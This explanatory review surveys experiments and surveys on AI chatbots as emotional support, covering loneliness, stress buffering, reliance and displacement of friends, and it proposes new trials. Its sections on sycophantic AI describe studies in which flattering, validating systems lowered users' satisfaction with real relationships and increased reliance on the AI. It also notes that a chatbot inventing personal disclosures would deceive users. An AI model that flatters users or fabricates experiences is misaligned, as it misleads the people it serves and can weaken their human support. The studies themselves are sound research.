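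Emotional support reduced stress and worry by making the partner seem supportive, and this effect was stronger when the partner was human. Support reduced worry more when the partner also disclosed something personal. But a chatbot that only talked about itself reduced stress less than one that did not respond to the person's stress at all. If the man who missed his sister's birthday dinner wrote about the quarrel and the chatbot replied only that it had family troubles too, he might well think it had changed the subject.

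MSU's *Hey Siri, I'm feeling stressed* says that Meng used a chatbot development platform. Such tools typically relied on replies written in advance, whereas current models write a new reply to each message and can recall what a user told them last week. The weaker effect of the chatbot's support may therefore have come from clumsy replies, and later experiments found that readers often prefer an AI system's wording to a person's. But better wording doesn't give a chatbot personal experiences to disclose. A story about a quarrel with its sister would be invented, and a user who realised this might feel tricked.

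Disclosure by the partner also doesn't give the user anyone to help. Meng and Dai's results suggest that hearing something personal in return can make comfort more effective, but they don't show whether people benefit from giving comfort.

### A peer, a chatbot or a journal

Li, Folk, Singh, Ungar and Dunn (2026) compared texting a person with texting a chatbot over two weeks. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they recruited 296 first-semester university students and randomly assigned each to text another first-year student every day, text a chatbot called Sam every day, or write a one-sentence journal entry. Students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and on day 15, and a short survey every day.

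The researchers had tried to make Sam an ideal friend. It listened, validated feelings, showed enthusiasm for good news and remembered earlier conversations. Li compares their instructions for Sam to a description of a perfect roommate in Hepburn's interview, *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed.

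| | Peer | Chatbot | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in loneliness after two weeks | About −9% | About −2% | About −2% |
| Perceived isolation | Lower than with the journal | No improvement | Comparison group |
| Positive mood | Higher than with the journal | No improvement | Comparison group |
| Negative mood | Lower than with the journal | Lower than with the journal | Comparison group |
| Continued after the study ended | 33% | 14% | 3% |

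A student who began with a loneliness score of 40 would have ended at about 36.4 with a peer and 39.2 with the chatbot. That difference isn't large, but it came from texting one stranger for two weeks. Loneliness fell by about as much with the chatbot as with the journal, so the results don't suggest that the chatbot had a small benefit that a larger study might have confirmed.

Sam eased negative mood but didn't reduce loneliness over the two weeks, so Li calls it a "digital painkiller". The companion chatbot that De Freitas and colleagues tested also seemed to bring only short-lived relief.

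Barratt (2026) reports that students felt as close to the chatbot, Sam, as others did to their human partners. They also wrote to it about as often, averaging eight to ten messages a day. The researchers had a GPT model rate the empathy in about 2,000 of the daily conversations. It rated Sam's messages as more empathetic than the human partners', but rated what students wrote to Sam as much less empathetic than what they wrote to each other.

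Li infers from this that chatbot users may have missed out on the benefit of giving support. In the UBC account, Li says that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back", whereas giving and receiving support makes people feel that they matter.

### What else the peers had to offer

The difference in empathy fits Li's suggestion, but it doesn't show that giving empathy reduced anyone's loneliness. Students may have written more kindly to peers than to Sam because they were already starting to like their peers, or because Sam never had a bad day that called for sympathy. Barratt points out that the ratings are uncertain, since nobody knows exactly how the GPT model produced them.

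The peers also differed from Sam in ways unrelated to giving support. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that students met their peer briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. Even a short meeting may have made it easier to trust the other student, and students who used Sam had no equivalent meeting.

More importantly, each of them gained a real acquaintance. About a third of the pairs exchanged contact details. A fellow student can invite someone to a study group and introduce her to other people, a possibility Li also mentions. The loneliness questionnaire has questions about feeling left out and lacking companionship, so a student who now knows somebody on campus can truthfully give less lonely answers, even if she never comforted that person.

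Peers also shared the experience of starting university, so "me too" from a homesick peer, unlike from Sam, is evidence that homesickness is normal. A peer's attention was also partly voluntary, whereas Sam would have answered anybody. The researchers required only one message a day, so a student who received nine could take most of them as a sign of interest, much as the trivia players did when their partner chose to watch them.

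The psychologist Nicholas Epley has another explanation. He thinks conversations with chatbots fail to create connection because people don't get "that sense of being known by another person" (Fortune, 2026). This would explain why Sam's empathy had so little effect on loneliness. It fits less well with the finding that students felt as close to Sam as to their peers, unless feeling close to someone is quite different from feeling known.

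Of these explanations, gaining an acquaintance seems at least as likely as giving back, because it changes what the questionnaire measures. The two may also work together, since people often become friends by doing each other small favours. Li and colleagues' experiment can't separate them, because a classmate and a chatbot differ in both respects. In the experiment, a new classmate reduced loneliness more than an attentive chatbot did, and students got some relief from negative mood without needing to give anything.

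The results may also depend on who took part. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, and they had hundreds of potential friends nearby. Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks an AI companion might still be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults. Like the earlier chatbot experiments on loneliness, this one did not test stress buffering.

### Support that leaves no debt

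The need to give something back can also put people off asking for help. A 45-year-old woman with two teenagers and an ill mother may badly want to talk to a friend about her marriage, but hold back because she would feel obliged to listen in return and doesn't have the time. She can talk to a chatbot without taking on that obligation. The diary results offer some evidence for this, since giving support back was associated with worse moods among people in their forties, the group with the most competing demands.

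Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* describes research in which people felt similar immediate benefits from disclosing their feelings to a chatbot and to a person. It suggests that a chatbot might help those who find confiding in people too expensive or too emotionally difficult. That difficulty can come from fear of being judged as well as from feeling obliged to return the support.

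One-sided support can be acceptable when both sides understand it that way. Clients don't comfort their therapists, and few would feel better if they had to. Li thinks AI could be useful in one-directional relationships like this, even though it is a poor substitute for a friend. If therapy can help people who give only money in return, then some benefits of receiving support don't depend on giving it back. Giving support back may be more important in friendship than in therapy, because friends expect to matter to each other.

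But a person who never wants to owe anybody anything makes it harder for others to feel needed. If giving support is good for the giver, the woman's friend loses something when the woman talks to a chatbot about her marriage instead. The friend might have been glad to be asked, and might later have found it easier to ask for help in return.

### How to test giving separately

Researchers could isolate giving by keeping the chatbot and adding someone to help. Suppose they gave 600 new students access to the same supportive chatbot for two weeks and randomly divided them into three groups:

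- The first group only uses the chatbot.
- The second also answers a short request for advice each day from a real student at another university. The next day, they hear whether the advice was useful.
- The third reads the same requests and writes answers of the same length, but knows that the requests are old and nobody will read the answers.

All participants would receive the same kind of support from the same system. They wouldn't meet the students asking for advice, learn their names or hear from the same one twice, so they wouldn't gain an acquaintance. The third group is there because reading or writing about other people's homesickness might be comforting by itself.

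If Sam failed in Li and colleagues' study because students didn't give support, students who help someone should become less lonely than students in either of the other groups. If they don't, Sam probably failed more because students lacked a real acquaintance, or someone who knew them. A positive result still wouldn't show whether people benefit from returning help to the person who helped them, since students here receive support from a chatbot and give it to a stranger.

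Another version could test the effect of being needed. Some students would advise the same person throughout and know they were that person's only adviser, while others would know that five people were giving advice. Both groups could give the same amount of help, but only the first would have reason to think the person depended on them.

The researchers could also test for buffering by continuing the study until after the first exams, recording how much stress each student had been under, and checking whether giving support weakened the link between that stress and later symptoms of depression.

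## What weeks of AI support do to users and their other relationships

Stress usually harms people over weeks or months, but most experiments on AI support end within an hour. Longer trials can show whether the relief accumulates and what happens to users' relationships with friends and relatives, who may already be protecting them from stress. If an AI system weakened those relationships, users could end up with less protection even if every conversation made them feel better. UBC Psychology reported that two weeks of texting a chatbot reduced new students' loneliness no more than keeping a journal did. Other researchers have followed users for longer.

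### What an affirming AI provides

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 American adults between January and April 2026. In the first, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important four kinds of support would be in a conversation about it, either with someone close to them or with an AI system.

In the second, 391 people discussed their situation with a sycophantic or a neutral version of GPT-4o and rated the support they got. For the neutral version, the model wrote an ordinary reply and then removed any validating or affirming language. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

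| Kind of support | Wanted more from a person than from an AI system | Rated higher from sycophantic than from neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (advice and new perspectives) | No significant difference | No significant difference |

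The sycophantic AI gave users more understanding and recognition than the neutral one did, and people want both mainly from other people. It was no better at giving advice. Cohen and Wills thought that esteem and informational support would help with most stressful events, and affirmation seems to add only esteem support. Because the researchers removed both validation and endorsement from the neutral replies, the comparison can't show which one users valued.

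In the third study, 592 people named the person they would normally consult, discussed their problem with one of the two systems, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). Both effects were somewhat larger when the person was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

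If the man who missed his sister's birthday dinner has just read that he was right, he may not call the old friend who would have asked what the dinner meant to his sister. But these were predictions, and the study did not observe the conversations. Some participants may also have felt less need to talk because the problem troubled them less, which would be a benefit.

### Three weeks of affirmation

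In the longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. The challenging AI questioned users' views and offered counterarguments. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks, each on a personal topic they chose from a list of 16. The AIs kept no memory of earlier conversations.

The researchers deliberately chose topics where uncritical agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so the results may exaggerate the effect of affirmation in ordinary conversations.

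| Outcome | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | Higher from the start, and rose faster |
| Preference for friends and family over the AI for personal advice | 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (0.20 standard deviations lower) |
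| Time spent with others | No significant difference |
| Affective well-being | No significant difference |

By the end of the three weeks, users of the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family. This is some evidence that weeks of affirmation can lead people to count on an AI, although wanting its advice is not quite the same as believing its help would be adequate in a crisis. Among reactions to the conversations, only the feeling of being understood grew over this period, while mood and certainty stayed flat or declined slightly.

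The drop in social satisfaction is small. A randomly chosen user of the neutral AI would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one only about 56% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the result needs replication. The drop is also relative to neutral AI. The group without AI filled in only the first and last surveys, so this result doesn't show that sycophantic AI left people less satisfied than no AI would have.

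Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction dropped because users' friends compared less favorably with the sycophantic AI. Users of the neutral AI felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the AI, while for users of the sycophantic AI the gap was only 0.13 points. The researchers estimate that this narrower gap explains 41% of the drop in satisfaction. But they could not assign the gap at random, so people who were having a bad month with their friends might have reported both less satisfaction and a narrower gap.

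Another possibility is that people who discussed quarrels with the sycophantic AI came to think worse of the other person. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, those who had used the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and considered that person's perspective just as much. This is a reason for some caution about the earlier experiments in which approval made people less willing to repair a relationship, because those compared approval with disapproval.

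For stress buffering, the unchanged time with others is reassuring, but the drop in satisfaction may matter more. In the Australian research that Cohen and Wills cited, people who found their relationships adequate were better protected than people who merely had them. A woman may see her brother as often as before but expect less support from him if she loses her job, because talking to him now seems like hard work.

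If the case for AI support is right, people without a confidant should benefit most. In this trial, the main effects of sycophantic AI were no different for people with weaker social networks. The trial tests the prediction only indirectly, because its main outcomes were feeling understood by people, intellectual humility, self-image and preferences for advice, not symptoms under stress.

In the last study, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions of the AI, without labels, and chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but not more likely to say that its advice was the most useful. People therefore can't be relied on to pick the support that fits their problem, even when a more balanced AI is available.

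### Warmth, mood and attachment over a month

A month-long trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much an AI behaved like a friend, for example by joking, expressing simulated emotion and talking about itself. The researchers did this by changing the numbers that a language model computes internally as it writes. They found a pattern in those numbers that went with friendly behaviour, and added or subtracted it:

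numbers used = normal numbers + λ × friendly pattern

At λ = 1 the model was very warm and sociable, at λ = 0 it was unchanged, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Five versions along this range talked with 2,028 British adults for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics, with a model that either had or lacked access to earlier conversations.

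Warm versions of the AI put people in a better mood than cold ones, but this effect shrank over the month. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale on the first day, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Moderate warmth was the most popular, and the warmest version put some people off. Access to earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, though participants clearly noticed it.

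Meanwhile, people became more attached. Each week they reported more sadness when their conversations ended, especially with the warm versions and in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Over the month, about 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. There was one additional case of this for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the warm version was combined with emotional topics.

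Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference in emotional or social health between people who used warm and cold versions of the AI. Their emotional health score combined measures of depression, anxiety and general well-being, while social health covered loneliness and social connections. The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), so any average benefit of warmth is likely tiny.

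People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This might mean that the emotional conversations did harm, or that the political ones did some good. To investigate, Kirk and colleagues ran a separate study in which 1,506 people had just one conversation. The emotional group ended the month with about the same emotional health as these people, while the political group did better. Since the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other, this is only weak evidence that emotional conversations took up time that could have been better spent.

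The finding about reliance is the most relevant to perceived support. People who discussed emotional topics wanted to bring their problems to the AI or act on its advice more than those who discussed politics did, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. So people can come to rely more on an AI system without their average health improving. This could still be compatible with pure buffering if few participants had a stressful month, because the benefit to those few would hardly change the average.

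The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues conflict on whether users come to feel more understood by the AI. That feeling rose over three weeks in one trial and fell over four weeks in the other. Kirk and colleagues asked about it once a week and included feeling connected to the AI, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked after every conversation. The trials also used different models and topics. It is unclear whether most users feel better understood the longer they confide in an AI system.

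### Trials with different comparisons

Comparing one AI with another can hide a benefit that both provide. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) avoided this problem by having 183 people either chat with Replika, a popular AI companion, or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

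In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both changes.

In that trial's best-known finding, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. The researchers randomly assigned the topics and whether people typed or spoke, but participants decided how long to talk, so the link may not be causal. For example, someone whose friends were away that month would have had more time for ChatGPT and more reason to feel lonely. People assigned to discuss personal topics also ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned to choose their own, after adjusting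 for how long they talked. This comparison is stronger evidence because the assignment was random, but the topic partly determined how long people talked, so adjusting for time may distort the result.

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with a similar result. Researchers in the CESifo economics network followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that people might feel better about a conversation with a chatbot yet end up lonelier.

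Other results are more favourable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness-oriented AI companion had better emotional and general well-being than students without one. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of research on adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots reduced stress by 0.41 standard deviations across six studies.

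These systems may have done better because they did more than affirm. According to the review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, the evidence for short-term relief is strongest for chatbots that deliver a structured treatment, such as exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) studied 254 adults who had been through a breakup. After one session with a chatbot that helps people think differently about the breakup, users were less distressed than people who only filled in surveys, and exploratory results suggested that a smaller advantage lasted a month. This fits Nils and Rimé's finding that the benefits of reframing last longer than those of comfort.

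### Why lonely users don't show that AI causes loneliness

People who use AI for companionship are often lonelier or less happy than other people. This reveals little about the effect of AI, because lonely people may be more likely to start using it. Suppose 100 of 400 people are lonely, and 40% of the lonely people and 10% of the others use an AI companion. If the AI has no effect on anyone, 40 of its 70 users are lonely (57%), compared with 60 of the 330 non-users (18%). If it instead relieves the loneliness of 10 of those 40 users, 43% of users are still lonely, so users remain much lonelier than non-users as a group even though the AI has helped.

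Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. Users whose main purpose was companionship had lower well-being than other users, although heavier use in general went with higher well-being. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the platform mainly for companionship. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they could not compare how lonely anyone felt before and after seeking support from chatbots, although Stanford's summary of the research, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, says that users with few social ties felt lonelier afterward.

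In the survey, people with smaller social networks had lower well-being, and using a chatbot for companionship did not weaken that link. If AI companions made up for a lack of friends, the link would probably be weaker among people who used them that way. However, the loneliest people with small networks may be the ones who turn to a chatbot, which could hide a benefit. Having few friends is also different from being under stress, so this result does not directly test whether chatbots buffer stress.

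The kind of help people seek from AI also seems to matter. Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, asked 1,090 people in China how much emotional support, companionship, information and practical help they got from AI, and sorted them into five groups. People who used AI heavily for emotional support and companionship had the lowest well-being, averaging 1.73, and also reported receiving the least support in real life. People who got little help of any kind from AI had the highest well-being, at 3.60. But those who relied on it most for information and practical help came second, at 3.18, so heavy use did not always go with low well-being.

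Differences like these could arise because unhappy people look for comfort. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) provide some evidence of this in *I am here for you*. They showed 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15 two conversations between a student and a chatbot. In one, the chatbot was warm and promised to be there for the student. In the other, it was kind but said that AI has no feelings. Adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot had worse relationships with family and friends and more stress and anxiety. Reading two short conversations could hardly have caused those problems, but many of the adolescents had used AI companions before, which could have contributed.

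### Whether AI displaces other people

Following the same users over time helps show how chatbots affect them, but it doesn't settle the question. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more at the start tended to use them more at the end, and those who were more engaged with chatbots at the end spent less time with people and had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing time with other people.

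The estimated effect through time with other people is a product of two associations:

(chatbot use and time with people) × (time with people and well-being) = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would therefore have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route, which is a very small difference. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because the researchers measured time with people only in the second survey, alongside the chatbot use and well-being it was supposed to link. If a user's closest friend moved away in the spring, that alone could explain less time with people, more time with chatbots and lower well-being by the autumn.

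The results are also uncertain because 63% of participants dropped out. Many of them had left the recruitment platform, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI. But people with lower well-being at the start were more likely to take part again. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured, but this can't fully account for differences they didn't measure.

More frequent surveys can show which change tends to come first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable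 measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but not the reverse. Both directions are plausible, and because the result depends on the questionnaire, it is a weak basis for choosing between them. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory.

Randomised trials avoid this difficulty, and so far they provide little evidence that affirming or warm AI makes people withdraw from others. But they assigned only a small amount of daily use. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, which would take little time away from friends. The trials therefore can't rule out that AI companions displace other relationships among people who choose to talk to them for hours.

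A chatbot could also displace support from other people without reducing the time spent with them. Nora might have lunch with Tom as often as before but take her problems to a chatbot. A measure of hours spent with others would not detect this.

### Experiments with a stressor

None of the trials above tested buffering, because none checked whether randomly assigned AI support made more difference under high stress than under low stress. Menzel and colleagues, for example, recruited only people who had been through a breakup.

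Two recent papers discuss the buffering hypothesis in connection with AI, but both treat support from people, rather than from AI, as the buffer. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* examines whether human support reduces the risks of relying on AI support for socially anxious students. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* examines whether such support weakens the link between social anxiety and dependence on chatbots.

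Laboratory experiments come closer because researchers can create the stress themselves. They can also measure each person before and after, so everyone provides their own low-stress comparison:

buffering = rise in heart rate without support − rise in heart rate with support

The review *Physiological Responses to Virtual Reality‐Based Stress Regulation and Relaxation Interventions* describes an experiment of this kind by Kothgassner and colleagues. Before a stressful task, 56 students in Austria spent five minutes in a waiting room. Some received support from a person in a real room. Others were in a virtual room with a computer-controlled agent, with an avatar representing a person, or with nobody. The agent and the avatar gave prewritten answers.

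After the task, heart rates had risen among students with the agent or no support, and were higher in both groups than among students supported by a real person. The agent therefore showed no sign of buffering stress, unlike the person. Heart rates did not rise significantly with the avatar, but the avatar and agent groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is only weak evidence that believing in a human supporter helped. With only about 14 students per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

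The experiment is also a poor guide to current AI, because answers written in advance can't respond to what someone is worried about. The real room differed from the virtual ones in other ways too, such as the physical presence of another person.

Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 297 people to talk to a person, talk to a chatbot or do neither. Talking to a person reduced loneliness more than talking to a chatbot did. Heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, fell in both conversation groups, which the researchers took as a sign that conversation itself requires some physical effort. The experiment didn't vary how stressed people were, so the results don't show how a chatbot affects someone under stress.

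Mayer, Lerch and colleagues (2026) measured the stress hormone cortisol in the saliva of 163 healthy people after a simulated medical consultation with a human doctor or a supposed AI doctor secretly controlled by a person. The doctor delivered bad news, so the supposed AI was a source of stress, not support. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a chatbot that retains data from a wearable device. In a four-week study of 60 adults, the comparison group also had a chatbot, and the researchers did not assign participants to groups at random.

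A better laboratory test would be easy to run. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) recommends the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an unresponsive panel. Researchers would measure cortisol before and after, and check whether it rises less when a person's artificial companion is present.

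They could also test the effect of believing that help is available, separately from the effect of the help. Before the task, they could tell a random half of the participants that they will be able to discuss it with a chatbot afterwards. If cortisol rises less in that half before anyone has used the chatbot, the expectation has protected them.

### The missing trial and its size

A laboratory task lasts minutes, so researchers would also need a trial in daily life. They could recruit a group in which some people will soon face serious trouble, such as workers at companies that have announced job cuts. Half, chosen at random, would use an AI system that validates their feelings, and the other half would play word games for the same amount of time. After a few weeks, everyone would report how much help they expected from AI and from other people if things went wrong. Two months later, the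 researchers would measure symptoms of depression and anxiety.

Researchers would have to measure stress by events that the chatbot is unlikely to cause or prevent, such as losing a job in a company-wide cut. Sorting people by how stressed they say they feel would hide the buffering. Support is supposed to make events feel less stressful, so the people the chatbot had helped most would end up in the low-stress group.

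The number of people needed depends on the pattern of benefit. Suppose the trial has four equal groups of *n* people: high or low stress, with or without AI support. Symptom scores within each group have a standard deviation of σ, so the variance of a group's average is σ²/n. The benefit of support at one level of stress is a difference between two averages, and its variance is 2σ²/n. From this follow the standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would vary by chance:

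- average benefit = (benefit under low stress + benefit under high stress) / 2, with standard error √[(2σ²/n + 2σ²/n) / 4] = σ/√n
- interaction = benefit under high stress − benefit under low stress, with standard error √(2σ²/n + 2σ²/n) = 2σ/√n

The estimate of the interaction is therefore twice as uncertain as the estimate of the average benefit. A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level when the effect is about 2.8 times its standard error. The table assumes σ is 10 points.

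| Points by which support lowers symptoms | Average benefit | Interaction | Total needed to detect the average | Total needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 under low stress, 6 under high stress | 3 | 6 | 348 | 348 |
| 2 under low stress, 4 under high stress | 3 | 2 | 348 | 3,136 |

In the pure buffering case, the interaction is twice as large as the average benefit, but its standard error is also twice as large, so detecting either effect requires 3√n/10 = 2.8, or about 87 people per group. In the other case, the interaction is only 2 points, so detecting it requires 2√n/20 = 2.8, or 784 people per group. That is nine times as many because the interaction is a third as large, and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the interaction's size.

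In practice, the groups with and without a stressful event would not be equal in size. If only one participant in five had such an event, the trial would need about 56% more people than with equal groups to detect the same interaction, or 4,900 in the harder case. Adjusting for starting symptoms would lower that to about 3,140 if they correlated with final symptoms at 0.6, because the adjustment would remove 36% of the variance. The trial would then need to recruit about 3,700 people to allow for 16% dropping out, the rate in the AI groups of Ibrahim and colleagues' trial.

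That is less than twice the size of Kirk and colleagues' main trial, but the assumed benefits are optimistic. An average benefit of 3 points is 0.3 standard deviations, far more than warmth added to emotional health over a month. If the benefits were a third as large, all the samples would need to be nine times as large, and detecting the weaker form of buffering would take more than 30,000 people. A first trial should therefore focus on the people likely to benefit most, those who have no confidant and may soon face serious trouble.
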